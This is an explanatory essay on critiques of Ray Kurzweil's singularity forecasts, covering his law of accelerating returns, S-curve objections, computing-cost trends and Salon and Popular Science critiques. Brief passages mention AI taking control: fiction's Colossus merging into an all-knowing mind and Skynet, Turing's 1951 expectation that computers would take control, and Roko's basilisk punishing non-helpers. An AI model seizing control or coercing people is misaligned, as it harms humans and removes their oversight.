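# "The Singularity Is Not Near": Critiques of Ray Kurzweil's Timeline, 2014 to 2018

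## Kurzweil's dates and the movement around them

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which technological change becomes so fast and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who built early reading machines for blind people and speech-recognition software, gave the idea its best-known timetable in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He predicted human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity in 2045. Human-level AI, which many writers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), means a machine that can do the intellectual work a person can do. Between 2014 and 2018, journalists, philosophers, economists and AI researchers criticized Kurzweil's timetable as unscientific, as religion in disguise, or as too early.

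### Good and Vinge

The idea of a technological singularity is older than Kurzweil's book. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann had described accelerating technology as approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Von Neumann seems to have had ordinary progress in mind. The statistician I. J. Good added the idea of self-improving machines in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that could far surpass the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this runaway growth an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first machine's designers would need to understand more about the human brain, or human thought, but considered it more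 probable than not that someone would build it before the twentieth century ended.

Vinge (1993) gave the argument new dates in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, writing that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He named specific years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, prepared the paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He saw four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that wake up, large networks that wake up along with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. The first three depend largely on hardware, and Vinge based his dates mostly on its steady improvement over the previous decades.

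Vinge saw the singularity as a sudden break. He thought the triggering event would probably surprise even the researchers who caused it, and he asked what the world would look like "a month or two (or a day or two)" later. Writers on AI now call this a hard takeoff, a jump from human-level to vastly superhuman AI within hours, days or months rather than years or decades. Vinge also described how he might be wrong. If single neurons compute far more than most people assumed, the hardware of 1993 might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. Engineers would then be unable to automate the design of increasingly complex chips, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s, and the singularity would not happen.

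### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil starts from technology in general, not from a machine that redesigns itself. His law of accelerating returns holds that the rate of technological progress grows exponentially, because each generation of tools helps people build the next. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) gives a simple model in which the power of computers is proportional to what people know about building them, and that knowledge, W, grows in proportion to the power of the computers. This gives dW/dt = kW, whose solution is ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil then adds that spending on computers also grows exponentially. The equation becomes dW/dt = k·e^(ct)·W, and its solution is a double exponential, in which the growth rate also keeps rising.

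Kurzweil's evidence is a plot of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. Computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He grants that no single technology grows like this for long. Each follows an S-curve, in which growth looks exponential at first and then levels off. He expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to end by 2019. But he counted integrated circuits as the fifth computing technology in a row to continue the trend, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors, and he expected three-dimensional circuits to be the sixth. Several critics doubted that there would always be a successor.

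The law's most quoted consequence concerns the whole century. People will not experience 100 years of progress in the twenty-first century, Kurzweil wrote, but "on the order of twenty thousand years of progress", measured at the rate of the time. The sum behind this is short. Suppose that the rate doubles every decade, and count each decade at the rate it reaches by its end. The first decade contributes 10 × 2 = 20 years of progress, the next one 10 × 4 = 40, and the last one 10 × 1,024 = 10,240:

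10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + ... + 1,024) = 20,460 years

Other figures of Kurzweil's fit the same way of counting. In the 2001 essay he promises a century of progress in 25 calendar years, and 10 × 2 + 10 × 4 + 5 × 8 = 100. The totals are smaller if growth compounds smoothly instead of jumping at the start of each decade.

| Period | Counted at end-of-decade rates | Smooth growth | Kurzweil's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
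| 1900 to 2000 | 20 years | 14 years | 25 in 2001, 20 in 2006 |
| 25 years from 2000 | 100 years | 67 years | 100 |
| 90 years from 2000 | 10,220 years | 7,370 years | 10,000 |
| 100 years from 2000 | 20,460 years | 14,760 years | 20,000 |

The 90-year figure comes from Kurzweil's talk for the Long Now Foundation, *Kurzweil's Law* (2005). According to the foundation's summary, he compared those 90 years with "the last 10,000 years". This looks like a slip, because by his reckoning the whole twentieth century amounts to only 20 or 25 years of progress at the modern rate, and the millennia before it add very little. His numbers are rounded illustrations more than the output of one formula, and one of them fits neither column. In *Reinventing humanity*, for The Futurist (2006), he expected 20 years' worth of progress by 2014 and the same again in the following seven years. The first 20 years'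 worth would take ten calendar years at end-of-decade rates, or twelve and a half with smooth growth.

An early objection appeared in *How Much Progress?*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. The blogger converted Kurzweil's figure of 20,000 years into a growth rate of 7% a year, which is again one doubling per decade. Anything that has always doubled every ten years has grown as much in the latest ten years as in all earlier time. Humanity would therefore have made as much progress between 1992 and 2002 as between one million BC and 1992, which the blogger thought plainly wrong. Kurzweil can partly answer this, since he holds that the doublings used to be slower. But most of the oddity remains, because on his own figures the first decade of this century counts for about as much as the whole of the last century.

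Kurzweil's projection depends heavily on how he measures the "rate of progress." In the endnotes to *The Singularity Is Near*, he uses the time new communications technologies took to reach a quarter of the US population: 35 years for the telephone, 31 for radio, and 7 for the World Wide Web. This time fell by an average of 1.6% a year from radio to the Web, and by 7.4% a year from the mobile phone to the Web. Kurzweil projected the 7.4% rate forward, which makes the rate of progress double about every nine years. At 1.6%, it would double only every 43 years, and the century would hold roughly 250 years of progress instead of 20,000. Kurzweil chose the steeper rate because, he argued, the fall had been speeding up all along, so the latest value is the best guide and may even be too low, but this choice makes his projection rely heavily on one pair of inventions.

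### Where 2029 and 2045 come from

Kurzweil took both dates from computing power, not from the 20,000 years. The running total reaches only 460 years by 2045, and half of the 20,000 falls in the century's last decade. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a page by AI Impacts, a research project that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs the argument for 2045 roughly as follows.

- All living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ calculations per second (ten billion people at 10¹⁶ each).
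- In the early 2030s $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second, and the world will spend at least $10¹² a year on computing. Each year's new machines will then match all living human brains.
- By the mid-2040s $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, so each year's new machines will be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence today.

Kurzweil places the singularity at the last of these stages. He rejects the early 2030s because he thinks the growth in intelligence will not yet be profound enough. AI Impacts finds this hard to follow. Something drastic should surely have happened by the time computing matches a billion human races, so that level might serve as an upper bound, but Kurzweil gives no clear reason why matching all of humanity every year would not already be drastic.

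The 2045 date also depends on the second layer of Kurzweil's double exponential, in which the growth rate itself keeps climbing. Kurzweil argues in the 2001 essay that even a large error in his estimate of the brain's capacity moves his dates by relatively few years. With yearly doubling this is true, since a tenfold error shifts them by a little over three years. But going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ takes thirty doublings. To fit them between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s, computing per dollar must double about every six months. At the yearly pace that Kurzweil reported in 2001, the last stage would arrive in the 2060s.

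Kurzweil measures his 2029 prediction by the Turing test, in which a judge converses in writing with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine. He has bet that a computer will pass by that year. He acknowledges that fast hardware is necessary but not sufficient. He expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, and thought this would keep pace because the resolution of brain scanners and the size of brain databases were doubling every year. AI Impacts notes that he never puts this progress into years or compares it with hardware progress, so his argument does not establish that the software will be ready in time. In June 2024 he repeated both dates in his sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, as the Romanian news agency Mediafax reported in *„Profetul” singularității*.

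### Three claims in one forecast

Kurzweil's timetable contains three claims, and a reader can accept one and reject the next. The first is that human-level AI will exist by 2029. The second is Good's claim that such an AI would then improve itself explosively. That could fail even if the AI arrived on time, for example because of diminishing returns, where each further improvement takes more effort than the one before. The third is that these developments will irreversibly transform human life by 2045. That could fail because the machines come late or improve slowly, or because the rest of the world takes longer to change.

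Kurzweil leaves sixteen years between human-level AI and the singularity, so his forecast does not need a sudden explosion. He expects people to spend those years merging with their machines, partly through tiny robots in the bloodstream that connect the brain to computers. He wrote in 2001 that, seen mathematically, "there is no discontinuity, no rupture". The curve looks vertical only to unenhanced people who live through it. In the appendix to the book, he considers equations that reach infinity on a fixed date, such as dW/dt = W², but sets them aside because finite matter and energy could hardly contain infinite knowledge.

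Kurzweil's account still includes self-improvement. He argued in the essay that once machines reach the human level, they will "necessarily soar past it", and he pictured scientists who think a million times faster than people do and so make a century of progress in an hour. Unlike Vinge, Kurzweil treats their work as a later stretch of the same curve. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, argued in 2007 that this fits poorly with Good's and Vinge's ideas, because if minds better than human ones start doing the research, trends that human researchers produced are a poor guide to what follows. Objections to a hard takeoff therefore apply mainly to Good and Vinge, and objections to extrapolating trends apply mainly to Kurzweil.

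### The Singularitarians

By the time the book came out, a small movement had formed around the idea. Mark Plus coined the word "Singularitarian" in 1991 for anyone who believed in the concept. *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000), by Yudkowsky, narrowed the term to people who think that creating a greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and who work to that end. Kurzweil uses it more loosely, for anyone who understands the coming change and has reflected on what it means for their own life. Today the word usually means someone who expects a singularity and thinks people should act to bring it about or make it go well, though critics often apply it to any believer.

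Also in 2000, Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to build superhuman AI quickly, but the institute soon turned to making such AI safe. From 2006 to 2012 it ran the Singularity Summit, an annual conference at which Kurzweil was a regular speaker. It then sold the Summit to Singularity University and in 2013 renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis, the founder of the X Prize, had announced Singularity University in 2009. It was an unaccredited private institute that taught a ten-week summer programme and shorter courses for executives, and its early backers included Google and Autodesk. The two organisations had little in common besides the word "singularity". Yudkowsky's worried about a hard takeoff that could go badly wrong, while Kurzweil's taught entrepreneurs to use exponential trends.

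The book had sold 255,000 copies and appeared in 17 languages by the time of Kurzweil's *celebrating* (2020), an anniversary page on his website. In December 2012 Google hired him as a director of engineering to work on machine learning and language. The senior post made it harder for reviewers to treat him as an eccentric with a good record as an inventor, since Google was one of the companies most likely to build the machines he was predicting.

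Commentary surged in 2014 because AI was in the news almost every month. Google bought the London AI company DeepMind in January. The film *Transcendence*, released in April, featured an uploaded mind and a runaway machine intelligence. In June the organisers of a contest in London announced that a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old boy had passed the Turing test, a claim that was widely derided. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* that summer. Elon Musk compared building AI to "summoning the demon" in October, and in December Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI could end the human race. Editors wanted someone to say whether any of this was likely, and Kurzweil's forecast was the one that gave dates.

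## Salon's objection that a rising curve is not evidence

Kurzweil gets his dates by extending curves, and the simplest objection is that a curve shows only what has already happened. A Salon essay published on 26 May 2018 makes this objection with almost no data. Critics had been raising it for years. *Waiting for the Rapture*, which introduced the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum's 2008 special issue on the singularity, said that a nanotechnology researcher, a philosopher and a semiconductor researcher would explain where singularitarian visions were myopic.

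### The essay's argument

The essay defines the singularity as the work of a self-aware AI that improves itself so fast that people can neither help nor understand it. The AI would then take care of scarcity, morality and arguments on the internet, and a lucky few people might merge with it. This definition combines Good's intelligence explosion with the speed Vinge expected. But the essay goes on to attack Kurzweil's reasoning, which assumes that growth in computer speed will continue indefinitely. Salon's writer never names him and mentions only "several mildly famous technologists".

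The writer then declares that there is no evidence for the singularity, and that even believing in "mildly human-like AI" requires considerable delusion, since spreadsheets and databases have no minds. In the writer's view, believers rely on "bare extrapolation", assuming that computers will keep getting faster forever because they have so far. The essay imagines a man who finishes the Star Wars trilogy in 1998 and plots the sequels on a chart. Allowing for advances in film-making, he concludes that the next film, which turned out to be *The Phantom Menace*, will be the greatest event in the history of cinema.

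In a longer parody, a steam engineer at a technology conference announces that the great steam engine is on its way. He has charts. He points out that engines have improved since the start of the twentieth century, that a Swedish company makes a five-cylinder model with 30 percent efficiency, and that many engines already regulate themselves with a governor, which holds their speed steady. He concludes that engines will one day upgrade themselves, and that faster engines will make faster engines until they reach light speed and travel in time. A time-travelling engine will then learn all secrets, cure death and rule the world justly. When the listener objects that steam engines only follow the tracks that people lay, the engineer replies, "Well, for now."

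The engineer adds that his listener has duties to the engine. He says it will know who supported steam research and who did not, and that anyone who withholds support is letting people die unnecessarily. The first claim resembles Roko's basilisk, a 2010 thought experiment in which a future AI punishes those who knew it might exist and failed to help build it. The second mocks the way some AI organisations appealed for money by citing the lives a superintelligence could save.

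Salon's writer concludes that graphs of efficiency are simple models, "not pictures of the world", and argues that people predict badly because they forget how strange history is, how little mathematics can capture and how slowly societies change.

In the rest of the essay, the writer argues that clever people believe in the singularity anyway because engineers have invented a religion with a god made in their own image. This god is also a ruler. Ancient elites who distrusted the crowd imagined a perfect king, and Renaissance writers thought the right education could produce a good prince. The modern version is a machine that takes in all the data and works out the proper response. The writer calls the benevolent despot a "monstrous notion", arguing that no king in 10,000 years of recorded history has deserved absolute power and that no machine ever will.

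### The perfect ruler

The despot argument is about whether anyone should want a singularity, so its strength doesn't depend on when the machine arrives, or whether it does. Readers who share the worry have a reason to limit what such a machine is allowed to decide, but not to doubt Kurzweil's predicted date.

Corey Pein, a journalist who moved to San Francisco in 2015 to found a start-up and write about it, took the political criticism further in a book published the same year as the essay. According to Los Angeles Review of Books' *Live Work Work Work Die by Corey Pein*, he calls Kurzweil's singularity the "theological expression" of Silicon Valley's attitude to innovation. He also places it in a line that starts with David Starr Jordan, the first president of Stanford University, who wrote a eugenics pamphlet and told the class of 1907 that democracy's final purpose was "an aristocracy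 of brains". Both ideas do give power to whoever is most intelligent, but an idea's ancestry is a poor guide to whether Kurzweil's predicted machine will exist by 2029.

Slate Star Codex's *In Favor Of Futurism Being About The Future* (2017) had already complained about this sort of criticism. It replied to a Boston Review essay that sorted futurists by their optimism and their belief in a singularity. The blogger first objected that the essay told readers what to think about the future without making a real argument for it. Salon's writer does make an argument, about extrapolation, but the portrait of the believers adds nothing to it.

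The despot passage also weakens the claim that extrapolation provides no evidence. It relies mainly on a long run of bad kings, which the writer extends to all future machines. This is reasonable, since 10,000 years of the same result is some evidence about the next case. But by the same reasoning, a century of cheaper computing is also some evidence, so it is too strong to say there is "none".

Sceptics also extrapolate, usually from slow progress. The American Scholar's *We Are the Borg* reports that in the autumn of 2014 Tomaso Poggio, a cognitive scientist at MIT, thought computers that could interpret images on their own were at least 20 years away. Google released a program that did so a month later. Later events undercut Salon's remark about delusion in much the same way, since millions of people were talking with ChatGPT within five years of the essay.

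### Exponentials and S-curves

The strong part of Salon's case is something the essay asserts without showing. Data from the early part of a curve cannot tell an exponential from an S-curve. Suppose that a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every two years. After t years it stands at 2^(t/2). Now give it a ceiling of 1,000. The usual formula for an S-curve is then

y = 1,000 / (1 + 999 × 2^(−t/2))

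and the growth rate at any moment is the exponential's rate multiplied by 1 − y/1,000. While y is small this factor is almost 1, so the ceiling hardly slows anything.

| Year | Exponential | S-curve, ceiling 1,000 | S-curve, ceiling 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 16 | 256 | 204 | 256 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,023 |
| 30 | 32,768 | 970 | 31,728 |
| 40 | 1,048,576 | 999 | 511,856 |

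After ten years the first two curves differ by 3%. The machines on Kurzweil's plot scatter around their trend by far more than that, so no statistical test on such data could identify the right curve. By year 20 one value is twice the other, and by year 30 it is more than thirty times the other. A forecaster who relies on the data alone can therefore identify the right curve only when the ceiling is already close.

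The last column shows that this uncertainty also limits the critics. Someone who knows only that a ceiling exists cannot say when growth will slow. If the ceiling is a thousand times higher, the halfway point comes twenty years later, and the data look just as exponential until then. A forecaster needs to understand the physics and economics that set the limit, because the curve does not reveal it.

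Theodore Modis, a physicist who forecasts with S-curves, accuses Kurzweil of mistaking the early part of such a curve for an exponential. In 2021 he tried to test this by counting milestones as important as nuclear energy, the transistor, the discovery of DNA's structure and the internet. The trend that singularity believers favour implied five in the previous twenty years, but Modis counted none. His count depends heavily on what he accepts as a milestone, and he made it a year before ChatGPT, which many people would now include.

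### Knees, and a chart that always points to now

Kurzweil often writes about the "knee" of the exponential curve, the place where slow growth seems to turn steep, and suggests that humanity has reached it. Modis and Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, both pointed out that an exponential has no knee. Moving along the curve by any number of years only multiplies every value by a constant, so every stretch has the same shape.

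Where an exponential curve appears to bend depends on where the graph ends. If a quantity doubles every two years, its curve reaches a tenth of its final height 6.6 years before the end of the graph, whether the graph covers twenty years or two hundred. Each year that someone redraws the graph to include the latest year, the bend moves forward a year too. Kurzweil's double exponential has the same problem, since its growth rate is itself a plain exponential.

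A knee in the curve can mean something if there is a fixed standard outside the curve. The year in which $1,000 buys as much computing as one human brain performs does not depend on how the graph is drawn. But the argument then depends on that standard, and Kurzweil has to defend his estimate of the brain's computing power and his belief that matching its speed matters. Hofstadter also complained that an exponential trend in technology is not a law in the physicist's sense. He left open a singularity in the distant future, and since ChatGPT's release he has moved a long way towards expecting dramatic change soon.

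The historian Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*, objects that Kurzweil's reasoning, taken literally, "quickly veers into the absurd". Kurzweil says that the twentieth century amounts to twenty years of progress at the rate of 2000, and that the next two steps of the same size will take fourteen years and then seven. If the steps keep halving, 14 + 7 + 3.5 + ... adds up to 28, and progress becomes infinitely fast in 2028. The absurd result comes from assuming that the steps keep halving. If the rate of progress doubles smoothly every decade, successive steps take 12.5, 6.6, 4.5, 3.4 and 2.8 years. These steps shrink more and more slowly, and their total grows without limit. An exponential never reaches infinity, which is also why the writer Ramez Naam told Gizmodo that "singularity" was too grandiose a word.

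In 2006, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, raised a different objection to the chart that Kurzweil uses to link technology with the history of life. Kurzweil (2001), in *THE SINGULARITY*, calls the merger of human and machine intelligence "the cutting edge of evolution on our planet". The chart is meant to show one acceleration running from the first cells to the personal computer. Its horizontal axis shows how many years ago each milestone occurred, and its vertical axis shows the time until the next one, both on logarithmic scales. The points fall close to a straight line that slopes down towards gaps of zero at the present day.

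Kelly showed that a chart built like this always puts the singularity at the time it is drawn, because of how people remember events. If they list about as many milestones from the last ten years as from the ninety before, and as many again from the nine hundred before those, each gap between milestones will be roughly proportional to its distance from the present, and the points will form a straight line. A Victorian who listed the railway, the telegraph and the telephone would have drawn the same line and predicted a singularity during Victoria's reign.

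The biologist PZ Myers complained that Kurzweil had picked many of the early events arbitrarily. Kurzweil answered by plotting lists from fifteen independent sources, which also gave a straight line. This answers the charge that he chose events to suit himself, but not Kelly's objection, because modern people compiled all fifteen lists and probably all remembered recent events in more detail. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who found a similar acceleration in lists of notable events, warned that memory might be creating it.

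Kelly's objection does not apply to Kurzweil's plot of computing speed per dollar. That plot uses calendar years and measured speeds, so it would look the same to someone in any later decade. The dates 2029 and 2045 come from that plot, so rejecting the milestone chart does not undermine them.

### New curves on top of old ones

Kurzweil's law already includes the reply that a new technology starts a new S-curve when the old one levels off. According to *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'*, he thinks people miss this because they picture progress as linear and do not realise that it is largely exponential.

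Kurzweil's reply is better than Salon's essay allows, since his plot does cover five kinds of machine. But the reply depends on when the next technology matures, as well as on there being one. If each technology has a ceiling a thousand times higher than the last and matures twenty years later, the series doubles every two years. If the successor takes forty years to mature, the series doubles every four. If it comes on time but raises the ceiling only tenfold, the series doubles about every six years. In all three cases new curves replace old ones, but the results differ greatly over a few decades. Five technologies give only four replacements from which to estimate the timing of the next.

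The reply also works better for some measures than for others. MIRI's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (2014), a post from the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, examines Kurzweil's claim that "every aspect of information and information technology is growing at an exponential pace". Clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second, is a clear exception. Desktop processors passed 3 gigahertz in 2002, and twenty years later the fastest had only just reached 6. Heat limited further increases, and no successor technology restored the trend.

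Other measures grew at very different rates. Between 1986 and 2007, the world's general-purpose computing capacity per person doubled every 18 months, while telecommunication capacity took 34 months to double and storage took 40. All of this growth is exponential, so a forecaster also needs to know the doubling time. Over twenty years, a quantity that doubles every 18 months grows about ten-thousandfold, while one that doubles every 40 months grows 64-fold.

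### Moore's law and AI computing after 2016

Developments in the chip industry tested the argument at about the time Salon's essay appeared. Intel had planned its next generation of chips for 2016 but did not ship them in volume until 2019. In 2016 the semiconductor companies issued the last edition of the international roadmap they had used since the 1990s to coordinate the shrinking of transistors. The pattern of transistors shrinking every two years, at a falling cost per transistor, was ending roughly as Kurzweil had expected when he predicted that Moore's law would last until 2019.

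The number of transistors in a product kept rising. Nvidia's leading data-centre chip had 15 billion in 2016 and its equivalent in 2024 had 208 billion, a doubling about every two years. But Nvidia achieved this partly by using more silicon, since the newer product joins two large chips. The three-dimensional circuits that Kurzweil expected as the sixth technology have arrived in memory, where manufacturers stack cells in hundreds of layers, but processors have gained less from stacking.

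The important measure for Kurzweil's dates is computing per dollar. In *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that this measure doubled about every two and a half years for graphics processors, the chips that run most AI. Kurzweil had assumed a doubling every year and an accelerating pace. In 2025 a $2,000 graphics card could perform about 2 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second at the low precision that AI uses, or 10¹⁴ for $1,000. At the slower pace, $1,000 would buy Kurzweil's 10¹⁷ around 2050 instead of the early 2030s. The thirty further doublings to 10²⁶, the level he used to date the singularity, would take another 75 years, until the 2120s.

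Kurzweil's later prediction requires less computing power, but still far more than that pace would provide by 2045. According to the publisher's description of his 2024 book, people in 2045 will connect their brains to AI and enhance their intelligence "a millionfold". He previously put one brain at 10¹⁶ calculations per second, so a millionfold increase means 10²² for each person. If the computing power that $1,000 buys doubled every two and a half years, it would reach that level in the 2090s.

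AI did not slow down when chips did. Ten days before Salon's essay appeared, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI published *AI and Compute* (2018), which reported that the computing used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Instead of waiting for cheaper chips, developers were buying many more of them, running them in parallel and training for longer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, later estimated that the computing used in training grew four to five times a year from 2010 to 2024, or a doubling every five to six months, still much faster than Moore's law.

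The OpenAI figure is also a good example of what Salon's writer was warning about. The biggest system on its chart was AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from October 2017. By March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, a doubling every 3.4 months would have multiplied the largest training run by about half a million. By Epoch AI's estimate, GPT-4 took roughly a hundred times as much computing as AlphaGo Zero, so extrapolating the curve would have overestimated growth by a factor of several thousand within five and a half years. Predicting that progress would stall would also have been wrong, because a hundredfold increase was enough to produce GPT-4.

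Cheaper software made up much of the difference. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. A score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later, a 750-fold drop. Chips alone would have cut the price by about a third in that time. Most of the remaining drop came from better training methods and from smaller models that match larger ones.

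This partly supports Kurzweil's reply. As one source of growth weakened, others took over, and the total kept rising. But they were not the successors he had in mind, and one of them, spending on training, cannot keep growing indefinitely. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024), by Ben Cottier and colleagues, found that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and projected runs of more than a billion dollars by 2027. If that growth continued, a single run would cost as much as the world economy produces in a year by around 2040. Spending on training must therefore level off before Kurzweil's singularity is due, and cheaper computing or better methods will have to supply all later growth.

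Slow progress in computing per dollar does little harm to Kurzweil's prediction of human-level AI by 2029, since developers found other ways to get the computing they needed. But it removes most of the support for his prediction of a singularity by 2045, because he chose that year based on how much computing $1,000 would buy. A singularity might still come by then, but the prediction would need a different argument. His claim about explosive self-improvement does not depend on these curves.

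### Becker's restatement

The astrophysicist Adam Becker updated the objection in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He argues that exponential trends end, that Moore's law had to end because transistors cannot be made smaller than atoms, and that no law of nature guarantees a replacement. Gordon Moore himself said in 2005 that the trend could not continue forever.

Becker is more interested than Salon's writer in what people expect the curve to do for them. His chapter on Kurzweil, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), describes a talk at which someone asked whether anyone in the audience would live for five hundred years. Kurzweil answered "Absolutely," provided they were still alive in five years, by which time he expected medicine to be adding to people's lives faster than they aged. He would leave instructions for future robots to scan his frozen corpse and bring back a version of him if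 he died before then. He also hopes to bring back a version of his father. The science journalist John Horgan reports in *The Singularity Cult* that Becker sees the same attitude in technology billionaires such as Jeff Bezos, who calls stasis humanity's greatest problem and wants to avoid limits on population and energy by moving into space.

These hopes depend on more than a rising curve. Becker also argues that brains and computers differ too much for anyone to copy a mind from one to the other. If he is right, even another thousand years of Moore's law would not bring back Kurzweil's father. This argument weakens the promise of immortality more than the first does, but it has little bearing on AI, which need not copy anyone's brain.

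Becker is right that all exponentials end, but this doesn't show that Kurzweil's dates are wrong, because the curve could level off above the human level rather than below it. Aircraft speeds followed an S-curve and flattened out around 1970, far above the speed of any bird. If AI levels off at some multiple of human ability, Kurzweil could still be right about 2029.

### Where the steam engine fits

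The steam engine is a good comparison for one step in Kurzweil's reasoning, from a measured quantity to something nobody measured. Kurzweil plots calculations per second and concludes that machines will match and then exceed human intelligence, much as the engineer charts the efficiency of engines and concludes that they will become wise and just. Both need an argument to connect the data to the conclusion, and more data points cannot supply it. Kurzweil relied on reverse-engineering the brain for that connection, but AI advanced through networks trained on huge amounts of text, without anyone first working out how the brain produces intelligence.

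The parody is unfair as a comparison of the two curves. A steam engine's efficiency is the share of heat that it turns into work, so it can never pass 100 percent. Thermodynamics reduces that maximum to about 65 percent for steam at 600 °C and a condenser at 30 °C. The Swedish engine, at 30 percent, could therefore improve by a factor of little more than two, and it is predictable that the efficiency curve must flatten, and roughly where. Computing per dollar has no such limit close by, so it could grow by many orders of magnitude in the twentieth century.

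Computing does have a physical limit, though a distant one. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and ordinary chips erase bits constantly. Kurzweil's $1,000 computer of the mid-2040s, at 10²⁶ calculations per second, would need at least 290 kilowatts if each calculation erased only one bit. At a more realistic thousand bits, it would need 290 megawatts, the output of a fair-sized power station. Kurzweil knows about this limit and suggests reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits but still exists only in prototypes. The parody is therefore wrong about human-level AI, for which physics leaves plenty of room, but closer to the truth about the billionfold growth Kurzweil wanted afterwards.

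A second difference is that an engine twice as efficient does the same work with half the coal, while a neural network trained with a thousand times more computing can often do things that the smaller one could not do at all. Researchers have measured this link between computing and ability many times, and have found that errors fall along fairly regular curves as computing grows. Nobody has measured a link between efficiency and justice. Most of the evidence on computing dates from after 2018, so Salon's writer could not have cited it, but it makes part of the missing step an empirical question.

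The joke about the governor has aged worst. A governor holds an engine's speed steady and has no part in designing the next engine, whereas computers have helped to build their successors at least since the first compilers, the programs that translate human-readable code into machine instructions. "Technology does not create itself", Salon's writer objected, and in 2018 people still did nearly all the research. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, estimated in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The two figures also form a steep curve, and extending it would repeat the steam engineer's mistake. They measure how much of the work Claude led, not whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find.

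## Popular Science's case from failed forecasts, and io9's reply

Four years before Salon's writer attacked the curves behind Kurzweil's dates, the technology journalist Erik Sofge looked at the history of such dates. In Popular Science's *The End Is A.I.* (May 2014), part of a series on myths about robots, he argued that science fiction had taught people to think of robots as smart and always about to become smarter than us. He thought sixty years of AI research suggested otherwise. He disputed the belief that machine intelligence was near and certain, but did not call it impossible.

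### Machines that wake up offstage

Sofge noticed that science-fiction writers tend to skip over how a machine becomes intelligent. In Vinge's novella *True Names* (1981), a program called the Mailman fights a group of hackers for control of the world's computers. The battle goes on for pages, but the program's origin takes up only a few paragraphs near the end. The US National Security Agency had cancelled an unthinking security program and accidentally left some code behind, which slowly grew. In the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), an American and a Soviet defence computer start exchanging data and merge into one all-knowing mind within minutes. Skynet, in the *Terminator* films, becomes self-aware about 25 days after someone turns it on. Sofge thought that Vinge's and Kurzweil's forecasts had the same gap, because neither explained how faster computers would produce a mind.

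A missing mechanism is a fair objection to an idea, but an origin in fiction is a much weaker one, because fiction can contain true ideas. The physicist Leo Szilard had already read H. G. Wells's novel about atomic bombs when Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933. According to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), Szilard read the remark in the papers the next day, went for a walk, annoyed, and thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

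Sofge's history is also incomplete. He credits von Neumann but not Alan Turing, who argued in 1951 that computers would probably surpass their inventors and that people should then expect them to take control. Good, who had worked with Turing, found it curious that hardly anyone outside science fiction discussed the problem.

Twelve years later, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi made a more careful version of the argument in *AI as Social Technology* (2026). They trace today's debates about AI to the science fiction of the 1990s, especially Vinge's, and call it a scandal that this dream still shapes those debates. They object that people are using a picture at least twenty years older than large language models to understand those models, but they don't conclude that the singularity is false because a novelist described it. They see a language model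 as a way of connecting its users with the people who wrote its training text, more like a market or a bureaucracy than a mind with plans of its own.

This is a reasonable account of where a model's knowledge comes from, but it doesn't establish what the model can do. A social technology might still do a person's intellectual work, which is all that human-level AI requires. Fiction also got some things right. *LLMs through the eyes of Vinge* (2026) finds an uncanny likeness to working with language models in Vinge's novel *A Deepness in the Sky*, where a medical condition called Focus makes people resemble the models.

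### Simon's and Minsky's deadlines

Sofge takes his failed forecasts from two founders of AI. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion within ten years. In 1965 he wrote that machines would be able to do "any work a man can do" within twenty years. Marvin Minsky said in 1970 that human-level AI was three to eight years away. Sofge accuses Vinge and Kurzweil of repeating this mistake, and blames such optimism for the decades in which AI researchers struggled to get funding.

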